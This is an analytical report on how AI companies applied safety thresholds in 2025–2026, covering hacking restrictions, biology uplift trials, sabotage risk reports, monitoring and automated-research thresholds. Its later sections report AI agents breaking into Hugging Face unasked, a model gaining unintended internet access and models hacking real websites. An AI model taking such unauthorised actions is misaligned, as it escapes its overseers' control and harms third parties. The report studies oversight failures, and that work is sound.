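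Willison (2026), an independent software developer, supported the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. Reason's *AI Companies Learn the Word No* found it notable that a major company had held a model back, but also saw plenty of self-interest, since Anthropic would look responsible and rivals would take longer to copy a model they could not use. The magazine also called the arrangement a cartel and worried that large companies could use safety arguments to shut out smaller ones.

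The Mythos decision comes close to the best kind of evidence for distinguishing real concern about misuse from convenience. No threshold required the restriction, no reliable filter existed, and Anthropic gave up sales to most of its customers. The invented probabilities used earlier for such a case were 0.6 if misuse was central and 0.15 if it was merely easy to guard against. Because the restriction also had commercial benefits, 0.3 is a fairer guess for the second number. The decision would then double the odds that misuse was central, moving someone who started at 50% to 67%.

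The sacrifice did not last long. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June 2 the company was extending access to about 150 more organisations, and that the first partners had found over 10,000 serious flaws. A week later, Anthropic started selling Fable 5 to everyone. Its *Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 System Card* says that safeguards stopped Fable 5 from doing high-risk hacking tasks. General customers had therefore waited nine weeks for a model at least as capable as Mythos Preview. In October, Anthropic opened three levels of access to security professionals who could show that they qualified.

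### OpenAI's first Critical rating

In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in hacking, the first time it had given any model that rating. With suitable tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. During one test, it found and exploited two previously unreported flaws.

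OpenAI had promised in 2025 to halt further development of a Critical model until it had adequate safeguards. It delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks but continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. By the time it announced the Critical rating, it had already concluded that the safeguards were sufficient, and it released the model two days later. The promise probably slowed the company down, but OpenAI decided both when the model had become Critical and when the safeguards were good enough, so outsiders could not easily tell how strictly it had applied the rule.

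Misuse was only one reason for the delay. Earlier that summer, during a hacking test, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had asked them to. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks to improve security. It then designed Astra's safeguards to stop both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model.

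To deal with malicious users, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more requests. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempted jailbreaks for hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in 12 still got past the training, so OpenAI also used classifiers and treated suspicious accounts more strictly. It warned customers that the protections would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. To deal with unauthorised actions, OpenAI monitored all external use in which Astra operated tools, which took significant computing power.

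This mixture makes Astra weaker evidence about misuse than Mythos Preview. A company worried only about its own models getting out of control would have adopted many of the same protections. It would have had less reason to reserve the most advanced hacking functions for approved defenders, so that restriction is the clearest sign of concern about misuse.

Companies therefore set firm limits on hacking in 2026, even though they still had no clean filter for it, and made the problem manageable by checking who the user was. The models' growing abilities seem to have driven the timing more than the 2025 cases did, since both companies justified their limits mainly by what their models could do. The cases still affected Anthropic's everyday defences, because the company built or improved classifiers after each of its two main reports.

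### Autonomous attacks spread anyway

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic found that the largely autonomous methods it had described in November 2025 had spread to every type of attacker it investigated, from state agencies to individuals. By then, anyone could download software that did much of what the Chinese group had built its own tools to do.

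An operator that Anthropic linked to the Russian state planned or carried out attacks on more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The operator also stole over 300,000 national identity records from a government body in North Africa. Criminals whom Anthropic suspected of belonging to the ShinyHunters extortion group used AI agents to do nearly all of the work when they broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. That theft affected far more organisations than either of Anthropic's main cases from 2025, but Anthropic stressed that it had picked notable examples rather than typical ones.

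Every hacking case involved Anthropic's less powerful models, so the limits on its strongest models did not prevent the misuse it was finding. The company found no malicious hacking on Fable or Mythos, and said their safeguards greatly reduced the models' ability to perform harmful tasks. The safeguards may well have helped, but Fable 5 had been on sale for under three of the nine months the report covers, few people had access to Mythos, and the attackers were evidently doing well enough with weaker models.

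The report's timing again raised the question of whether publicity was a motive. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and it published the report two days after one of its researchers announced his resignation over AI safety, as WDBO noted. But the report included indicators of compromise for the Russian operation, which answered part of the earlier criticism.

Google has also identified an attacker with a working exploit for a previously unknown flaw. Google believes the attacker used AI to help develop the exploit, and thinks it may have discovered the exploit in time to prevent a large attack.

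Attackers could also get around checks on customers by using someone else's access. In one of the ShinyHunters cases, Anthropic found that an attacker had spent about three weeks attacking other organisations using an AI service key stolen from a victim. An AI company can cancel a stolen key once it learns of the theft, but an attacker who has downloaded an open model can keep using it even after the company discovers the misuse.

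## Biology trials, and how well the risk could be measured

Companies had real hacking cases to study, but for biology they had to use tests to estimate the danger. In some tests a model answered questions, in others people wrote plans or solved problems on a screen, and in a few novices worked in a real laboratory. Quicker tests tended to produce more alarming results.

### Models outgrew the question tests

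The best-known question test is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which has 279 questions about fixing problems in virology experiments. In the version Anthropic used, a model had to select every correct answer to a question and no wrong ones. In their review for Epoch AI, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) report that expert virologists with internet access averaged only 22.1% on questions in their own sub-areas. They considered the VCT much more informative than the other two common tests because it covers know-how that people normally gain by working in a laboratory. In one of the other tests, models have to find errors planted in published procedures, but a real attacker could look up the correct version.

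Anthropic set its threshold of concern for the VCT at 22.1%, the experts' score. Claude Sonnet 3.7, which it had released without the stronger protections, already scored above that threshold, so the VCT could no longer help Anthropic decide whether Opus 4 needed them. Its other automated and written tests gave mixed results.

| Test | Anthropic's line | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks, with five attempts | Under 50% rules out concern; over 80% confirms it | 83% and 72% |
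| 33 questions on biological weapons | At least as good as experts on 27 | Better than experts on 17 |
| Four sets of laboratory biology questions | Human level on all four | Human level on three |
| Getting past the checks that DNA suppliers run | One complete, workable design | None |

Ho and Berg argued that such tests are much better at showing safety than danger. A model that does badly probably adds little risk, but a high score is ambiguous because the questions leave out most of the complications of real work. By mid-2025, the strongest models were scoring too well for companies to show they were safe this way. Question tests still made up about 40% of Anthropic's published biology evaluations, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Developers kept using the VCT into late 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) ranks its model among the best on the VCT's text-only questions,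 but treats the score as a measure of knowledge, not of ability to carry out an attack.

### Novices wrote better plans with a model

A planning trial is closer to the feared misuse because it measures what a person achieves with a model's help. In an early RAND exercise with 2023 models, 15 teams planned biological attacks. The plans from teams with a language model were not significantly more workable than those from teams with only the internet.

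Anthropic ran a similar trial for Opus 4. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans. The control group averaged 25%, the group with Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%. Anthropic divided the Opus 4 score by the control score to get an uplift of 2.53 times.

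In its threat analysis, Anthropic had set the acceptable limit at an uplift of 2.8 times and the start of significant additional risk at five times. Opus 4 was within the acceptable range, and every participant's plan still contained critical failures. But Anthropic thought the result was too close to the limit to rule out the danger, which contributed to its decision to apply ASL-3. This caution was reasonable because so few people took part. Anthropic gave a margin of 13 points on each of the two averages, and if the control group had averaged 22%, the same Opus 4 score would have meant an uplift of almost 2.9 times, which is over the limit.

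Ho and Berg found the upper limit of five times the control score hard to interpret, because it works out to 125% and Anthropic had published neither its grading rubric nor the range of possible scores. Outsiders could see that Opus 4 had helped people write better plans but could not judge how dangerous a plan scoring 63% was.

Few other companies had even this much evidence. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), published in July, credited only one of seven developers, Anthropic, with a human uplift trial. OpenAI published its small quiz study of ChatGPT agent the same month.

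Amazon later organised a larger planning trial covering all four kinds of CBRN weapon. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, compared people who planned with a model from the start to people who had only a search engine. Some of the second group returned on another day to improve their plans with the model. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. Some model-assisted plans contained instructions as good as an expert teacher's, but Gupta and colleagues confirmed a material benefit only for radiological weapons. Their model, participants and grading differed from Anthropic's, so their result does not show that Anthropic was wrong about Opus 4.

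Novices gained the most from AI models when they answered difficult questions on a screen. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 57 novices worked on problems from eight sets of biology tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. People with access to several models were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet (95% confidence interval: 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts on three of the four sets that had an expert comparison. However, only ten people did the written and multiple-choice questions, and a few participants found some of the published questions online.

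### The laboratory trial found no significant difference

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 laboratory pilot in which eight people followed basic biology procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic saw no benefit from Claude, but both groups did surprisingly well, which suggested that a lack of hands-on skill might be less of a barrier than many experts had assumed. The company then co-sponsored a larger trial through the Frontier Model Forum, together with Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics.

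*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) almost certainly reports that trial, since the same two organisations funded it. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers.

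The participants worked alone in a well-equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Staff gave them goals but no instructions. Three core tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus) were a proxy for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Four of the 77 people who could use AI models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who could not (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant. The group with models had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was significant either. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without. People with models also finished that task about six days sooner.

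Hong and colleagues found more signs of a benefit when they counted partial progress. They tracked 22 steps across four tasks, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. When they pooled the results, they estimated that models made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could have been anything from a modest decrease in the chance of success to a large increase.

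So few people succeeded that the trial was too small to settle the question. Hong and colleagues had planned for core success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is still good evidence against the most alarming interpretation of the question tests. If the models of mid-2025 had turned most novices into competent virologists, far more than four people would have finished.

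The result also surprised specialists. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 12% without models and 27% with them. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, wrote in a post for METR (2026) that several people had since lowered their estimates of current risk somewhat.

### Why the tests disagree

The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against directly comparing estimates such as the fourfold benefit on a screen and the absence of a clear benefit in the laboratory, because the studies measure different activities.

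Experts write the questions in tests like the VCT, and they know which details matter and what they are called. A novice may not know what to ask, or may not notice a wrong answer. Using a model well also takes skill. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often beat novices using them. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the participants with access to models never uploaded a picture of their work, and heavier users did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because watching someone perform a technique teaches more than reading about it.

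In a planning trial, graders can deduct marks for errors in a participant's plan, but the participant never has to find out why an experiment failed.

The laboratory results don't entirely fit the common argument that novices are held back by a lack of hands-on skill. Growing cells depends heavily on such skill, and more participants managed it than the researchers had expected. They struggled much more with assembling DNA, partly because the models often gave them incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. However, *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents beat the median expert at designing DNA fragments for assembly. In the study's laboratory checks, a robot correctly assembled DNA by following instructions written by a version of OpenAI's o4-mini. The novices in Hong's trial also had access to o4-mini, so the trial probably understates what the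 same models could do for someone who knew how to use them, or with better software around them.

No ethical trial can measure the outcome companies fear, which is someone making and releasing a dangerous pathogen. Hong and colleagues provided the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention. But an attacker might also be more determined than a paid volunteer and work for longer than eight weeks. The trial could therefore overstate or understate the risk, and nobody knows which.

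The trial also covered only novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* argues that a state programme might gain less from a model in relative terms, but that even a modest improvement could matter more because of the programme's staff and equipment. Righetti thought trials with expert teams would be much harder to run. Experts are harder to recruit, and success at new research is harder to define than success at an established procedure.

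### Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity"

When Anthropic introduced version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026, it acknowledged that biological risk had entered a "zone of ambiguity". Its models now passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the test results weren't enough to make a strong argument that it was high. The laboratory trial it had supported had not settled the question, and such studies took so long that stronger models were available by the time the results came in.

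Righetti described the same problem from the researchers' side: AI companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, but his trial had taken a team of four over a year. Four new frontier models came out while the participants were still in the lab. Money was a smaller obstacle, as the trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the VCT and $2.9 million for another leading set of biology questions. He proposed running a large trial about twice a year to check whether the quick tests were still meaningful.

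Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing one of its thresholds would build agreement about the danger and help persuade other companies and governments to act. It now conceded that its own uncertainty was a weak argument to put to outsiders. In the new policy, Anthropic also said it could not yet specify in detail which tests would determine whether a model had crossed a threshold.

This uncertainty continued with Claude Mythos Preview in April. Anthropic dropped several tests that earlier models had outgrown and relied more on specialists' judgement. It asked over a dozen experts to rate the model's help from 0 to 4. The median was 2, which Anthropic regarded as a meaningful sign that a model could help people make known weapons. Anthropic still found it "hard to be confident" about whether the model had passed the threshold for known weapons, but it applied strong classifiers anyway. In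 June, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having passed that threshold.

### Proposals for earlier warnings and shared standards

After the release of Mythos 5, one commentator argued that thresholds based on a finished weapon make it too easy to conclude that a model is below them. A company needs evidence about nearly every step on the way to a weapon to show that a model has crossed such a threshold, but can conclude that it hasn't by pointing to a single step that is missing or uncertain. There will always be such a step, because nobody can ethically test the whole process.

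The commentator proposed keeping the existing thresholds as red lines and adding warning levels before them. Each warning level would depend on something a company can measure, such as how quickly people finish a trial task with the model or how much they have to correct its work. The company would decide in advance what protections each level required. Choosing them beforehand would make it harder to explain away an uncomfortable result. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds already work somewhat like this proposal.

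The Opus 4 trial shows how hard it would be to set such warning levels, since a slightly different control score could have put the model over Anthropic's limit. The levels would require larger trials than companies usually have time for, or would have to rely on automated tests that soon become too easy for models. The commentator did not say what the levels should be.

Besides measuring the danger, a company has to know whether its protections are adequate. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* found no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work, how they compare between models, or how to strengthen them as capabilities increase. It recommends that companies report results on shared tests, including how often their safeguards block harmless requests. It also recommends separate results for each way of offering a model, since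 vetted researchers and the general public may get different protections. The paper outlines a scale of "safeguard levels" for judging whether protections are adequate against different kinds of attacker.

In a study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting information relevant to both research and weapons, despite the models' safeguards. The safeguards may have been weak, or they may have worked as intended, since companies deliberately allow much of this material for legitimate science. Researchers can't tell which from this figure without a common standard for what a model should refuse.

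### Whether biology was really easier to measure

Biology only partly met the condition of having an interpretable test. Companies could easily find out that a model knew a great deal of virology, which gave them grounds for doubt, but even an eight-week trial could not establish whether that knowledge would help someone cause a catastrophe. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore adopted safeguards without proof of harm. Ho and Berg thought Anthropic's precaution was largely justified. Righetti advised companies to build safeguards before a trial showed they were urgently needed, because good filters take months to develop.

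This makes the safeguards somewhat better evidence of concern about misuse. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company had a 0.8 chance of acting on results this mixed if misuse was central to it, and a 0.5 chance if it merely found biology convenient. The odds that misuse was central would then rise by a factor of 1.6, which replaces the earlier figure of about 1.3 for a single company. Someone who started out 50% confident that misuse was central would become about 62% confident.

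A sceptic could reply that the convenience explanation predicts companies would act on quick tests. If doubt is enough to trigger a safeguard, a company needs only a quick test that models will eventually pass, even if the result is inconclusive, and biology had several such tests. On this view, the 0.5 is too low, because ambiguous results were enough to trigger a safeguard that was already built and cost little to run.

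The reply is persuasive, but it doesn't explain why similar doubt led to different rules elsewhere. Anthropic's software test for automated research was also fairly cheap, yet passing it triggered no automatic protections. The danger was harder to measure in that case, but a cheap test still can't by itself explain the difference. Either Anthropic was more worried about biology, or it could promise more there because it knew how to build a filter.

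The laboratory trial was the best available experiment, and a company could have cited its finding of no significant difference as a reason to relax its filters. Four months later, Anthropic instead launched Fable 5 with its broad block on biology questions. Fable 5 was much more capable than the models in the trial, so Anthropic had good reason not to rely on a result from 2025.

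## What happened to the thresholds for automated AI research

If automated AI research had displaced misuse in the companies' binding rules, the rules on automated research should have tightened first. Models became much better at research in 2025 and 2026, which gave Anthropic and OpenAI many chances to apply these rules. By August 2026, Anthropic had not treated any model as crossing its threshold for automated research, and OpenAI's July models were still below High in self-improvement. The models may have fallen short of the thresholds, but Anthropic also redrew its thresholds as its models improved, and OpenAI read one of its own rules narrowly the first time it mattered.

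### Models passed the checkpoint for software tasks

Anthropic's 2023 policy had a threshold for autonomous replication, meaning a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running. In October 2024, Anthropic decided that these abilities, at the levels it had first considered, did not need ASL-3 protections. It turned the threshold into the checkpoint of two-to-eight-hour software tasks, and reaching that checkpoint did not automatically trigger protections.

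Models passed the checkpoint quickly. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed tasks of about an hour and a half in early 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12-hour tasks a year later. Task length therefore doubled about every four months. On this trend, Anthropic's best models would have entered the checkpoint's two-to-eight-hour range around May 2025 and left it around January 2026.

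When Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025, one critic wished the company had required those protections at the checkpoint, which its models seemed to be reaching, and stronger ones for models that could replace its researchers. Anthropic applied ASL-3 security to Opus 4 anyway because of concerns about biology.

### Anthropic rehearsed its safety argument on Opus 4

Anthropic had promised that if a model reached AI R&D-4, the level at which it could do an entry-level researcher's whole job, the company would argue in writing that it had dealt with the risks from misaligned models. As practice, it finished a pilot report in October 2025 on Opus 4, which it had judged to be below that level. In it, Anthropic (2025) assessed the risk of sabotage, meaning actions by the model itself that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, such as tampering with safety research or with its successors'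 training data.

Anthropic argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work, bad at covering its tracks, and unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations. It then went through nine ways in which sabotage could lead to catastrophe and concluded that the overall risk was very low but not completely negligible.

Because Opus 4 was below the threshold, Anthropic called the pilot report "not currently load-bearing" under its policy. It still asked an internal team and METR to review the report, and it gave METR an unredacted copy and the internal evidence it had used to rule out the threshold (METR, 2025). Anthropic had also started preparing for biology risks before its policy required it to. That work produced filters that checked every conversation, whereas the pilot mainly produced an argument, and two of the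 argument's three claims depended on the model's weaknesses. Anthropic expected that fairly near-future models might be able to undermine many of the tests supporting the argument.

### A survey of 16 employees

When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage report for every later model that was clearly more capable. It published the one for Opus 4.6 on February 10, 2026, and announced that the model had not reached AI R&D-4. But it admitted that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like.

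Most of the automated tests had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) shows that this result was less clear than it looked. Five of the 16 had at first given a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had either been thinking of another threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the question, so the accurate count was 15 out of 15, with one answer missing. In its original review, METR called the miscount a significant issue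 and expected Anthropic to correct it.

A larger problem was that the survey's lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 employees had privately put the chance at 40%, they could all have chosen that answer, and Anthropic would have reported the same result. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage. It also thought the survey's wording could have nudged employees towards low answers, since the key table referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic had followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, though METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard.

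METR also disputed Anthropic's argument that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research. METR replied that AI could greatly speed up progress well before that point. For example, AI systems might do all the engineering, run every experiment and analyse the results, while people only chose the overall direction.

Despite these objections, METR agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. METR based this judgment on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field. Anthropic therefore probably reached the right conclusion on inadequate evidence. METR's review also had a weakness, because Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, but Anthropic made no redactions and METR published its criticisms.

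Anthropic treated uncertainty about biology differently from uncertainty about automated research. It applied protections to Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the biology threshold, but it declared Opus 4.6 below the research threshold even though this had become difficult to establish. The second decision made little practical difference, because Opus 4.6 already had the required security on account of biology, and the sabotage report largely supplied the required argument. The decision is thus only weak evidence that Anthropic cared less about automated research.

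### Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone

Two weeks later, on February 24, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it thinks the industry should do, and it makes no unconditional promise to meet the standard it recommends for the industry. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

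This change weakened the rules on both misuse and automated research, but Anthropic kept firmer commitments on biology. In the July 2026 version, it promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections for models that could help people make known chemical or biological weapons, with classifiers at least as robust as the first ones. For automated research, it plans ambitious security projects, central records of all critical AI development, regular tests of its models' alignment, and better internal testing of its safeguards. It says it cannot by itself "make guarantees about the safety level of AI this advanced".

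The new policy also has no equivalent of AI R&D-4. Its only threshold for automated research is met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. Anthropic acknowledged that it might make sense to add earlier thresholds with lighter requirements.

A separate category, for misaligned models in high-stakes settings, fills part of the gap. It covers models that an organisation relies on heavily and that could plausibly sabotage its work. Models are likely to meet this description before research is fully automated. Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months, whether or not a model has crossed a threshold. In the first report, from February 2026, Anthropic listed its ASL-3 protections against known biological weapons, but for automated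 research it listed only that it would continue to monitor the models' abilities and assess them for dangerous goals.

The new policy is stricter on automated research in one respect. If Anthropic develops a model that crosses the research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it promises to delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It also promises to delay if every competitor with such a model has strong protections and Anthropic's are worse. It made neither promise for its biological weapons thresholds. But the first promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, and Anthropic expects to often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. The promises may therefore never take effect if the race is close and companies reveal little.

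### The definition kept changing

Anthropic twice changed what it meant by a doubling in AI progress in the five months after it introduced the new policy. In April, it specified that the overall pace of progress had to double, not just researchers' productivity. In July, it decided that a model would not cross the threshold if the overall pace was steady or slowing, even if AI had made progress far faster than it would otherwise have been.

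Suppose new improvements had become so much harder to find that progress would have fallen to half its old speed without AI, and AI research restored the old speed. AI would then have doubled the pace of progress, but Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed. It reasoned that the existing trend could continue in this way, and it wanted the threshold to mark the start of runaway self-improvement. The distinction is reasonable, but it makes the test depend on an estimate of how fast progress would have been without AI, which nobody can observe. Anthropic conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". This supports the idea that biology got stronger protections partly because its risks were easier to test for.

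The doubling may also come too late to serve as a warning. Anthropic wrote in its August report (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*) that the most serious danger would be a year in which effective compute grew between a thousandfold and ten-billionfold, and it described a doubling in the pace of progress as a potential early warning. But by its 2025 estimate, two years of progress in one would already multiply effective compute roughly a thousandfold, so the warning would come when growth was at the bottom of the dangerous range.

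### Claude came to lead a quarter of the work

In August, Anthropic still judged that it had not reached the threshold, though SiliconANGLE quoted it as "less confident in this assessment" than before. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company saw signs of acceleration in its models' ability to automate research but was not slowing development broadly. By then, Anthropic was using the unreleased Model 2 internally.

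Anthropic used a new test for whether a model could replace its researchers. Models had to find the causes of problems that its staff had already solved, excluding those that Claude Mythos Preview could reliably handle. Mowshowitz reports that Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%, against the 85% that Anthropic thought would indicate a full substitute for its research staff. Anthropic also believed that AI had less than doubled the speed of its progress. These results are better evidence than the February survey because Anthropic named a score that would concern it and showed how far below that score its models were.

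Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August came out a month later. The company's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the estimate as one of three measures meant to help the public follow the pace of progress. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic gathered about 15,000 tasks from its records for July and sorted them into categories. Claude investigated how the company did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was, on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

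On this scale, Claude "leads" a task if it can do most of the work from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously, but it was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of it. The estimate is limited because Claude models did the rating and the remaining tasks may be the hardest and most important.

Claude could lead a quarter of the work and still be far from replacing the whole research staff, so the estimate does not prove that Anthropic misapplied its threshold. But removing AI R&D-4 left the company without its rule for the early stages of automation, and over the next six months the share of the work that Claude led grew from almost nothing to a quarter.

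People also checked only a tiny share of what Claude did. IT之家 reports that in August one system blocked about one in every 47,000 agent actions, out of more than a billion. Other monitors flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, and staff reviewed the 50 or so most serious. The low rate of blocked actions could mean that Claude rarely did anything dangerous or that the blocking system missed some dangerous actions.

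Mowshowitz thought the revised wording for automated research was harder to follow but acceptable. He was more worried about the habit of changing thresholds. He expected Anthropic, or any other leading company, to change a threshold or find a way around it if a model technically crossed it but seemed harmless. He also expected the company to act as though a model had crossed a threshold if the model seemed obviously dangerous but was technically below it. Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview fits the second prediction. The first remains untested for automated research, because Anthropic changed the definition before announcing that any model met it.

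### OpenAI rated its models High in everything except self-improvement

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* from February 2026 treats the model as High in biology and hacking but not in self-improvement. In July, OpenAI gave all three GPT-5.6 models the same ratings. It also used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on a standard AI chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks of these models.

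A High rating in self-improvement would have added little to OpenAI's obligations, because it requires strong security, which OpenAI already had to provide for any model rated High in biology or hacking. OpenAI therefore had almost no practical reason to avoid the rating, so its absence is limited evidence of the company's priorities. The weakness of the requirement is better evidence, because OpenAI chose it when it wrote the framework in 2025.

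### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's rules on misalignment got their first serious test when GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model rated High in hacking. The framework called for safeguards against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities when OpenAI used a model with that rating widely inside the company.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without the required misalignment safeguards. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the accusation could be the first test of Senate Bill 53, which since January had required large developers to follow their own frameworks. A violation could cost OpenAI millions of dollars. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing" because the law lets companies write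 the rules themselves.

OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that were both High in hacking and able to work independently for long periods. It had clarified this in the safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex. The company's tests had not shown such independence, and its internal safety advisers had agreed. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode replied that the rule did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release. California's attorney general would not say whether the state was investigating.

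OpenAI's reading is defensible, since a model that cannot work alone for long has less opportunity to cause harm by itself. But OpenAI published the clarification with the first model to which the stricter reading would have applied. It also treated uncertainty about misuse and misalignment differently. It applied the misuse safeguards as a precaution, although it lacked definitive evidence that the model was High in hacking. It had no definitive test for long-term independence either, but there it relied on indirect tests and did not apply the misalignment safeguards. Equal caution would have led it to apply both sets of safeguards.

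This is some of the clearest evidence that protections against misuse were stronger in practice than protections against the risks of autonomous AI. OpenAI had misuse safeguards that it could extend to a new model, whereas protections against a misaligned model were less developed. It may have made this choice because it put misuse first, or because it applied whatever safeguards it had ready.

### Incidents did what the thresholds had not

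The dispute became more serious in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had properly implemented its internal safeguards against misalignment.

OpenAI then imposed controls that no self-improvement rating had required. On August 18, it announced a two-week pause of some training. Soon after the break-in, it also determined that GPT-6 Astra might reach Critical in hacking. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the framework required safeguards even for internal use, because of the model's hacking abilities and its ability to act on its own. OpenAI had defended the same reading of the rule in February, but it now accepted that both conditions held.

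OpenAI encrypted saved versions of Astra and restricted access to them. It monitored Astra whenever the model used tools inside the company and alerted people who could stop the model's work. Astra had to pass alignment tests before staff could use it, and OpenAI limited its use at first. OpenAI paused any work that did not meet these requirements until it did.

A second pause followed within weeks. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that it had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI has since run its frontier training without live internet access and required a review before a model moves from research to staff use.

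These pauses are the strongest evidence that concern about autonomous AI could constrain a company. Unlike a biology filter, a pause in training delays the next model in a race with competitors. But OpenAI paused because its models had escaped the environments meant to contain them, not because AI was speeding up research too much. Neither company had yet slowed down under a rule about the pace of progress.

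Anthropic's response was milder. According to Mowshowitz, it reviewed its own tests after the events at OpenAI and found that models had unintended internet access in 141,006 runs and hacked real websites in three incidents. It raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. It also reviewed Model 2 before using it widely inside the company, and first tried it where controls were better.

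Both companies had adopted their biological safeguards without waiting for an incident of this kind.

### How this bears on the claim of displacement

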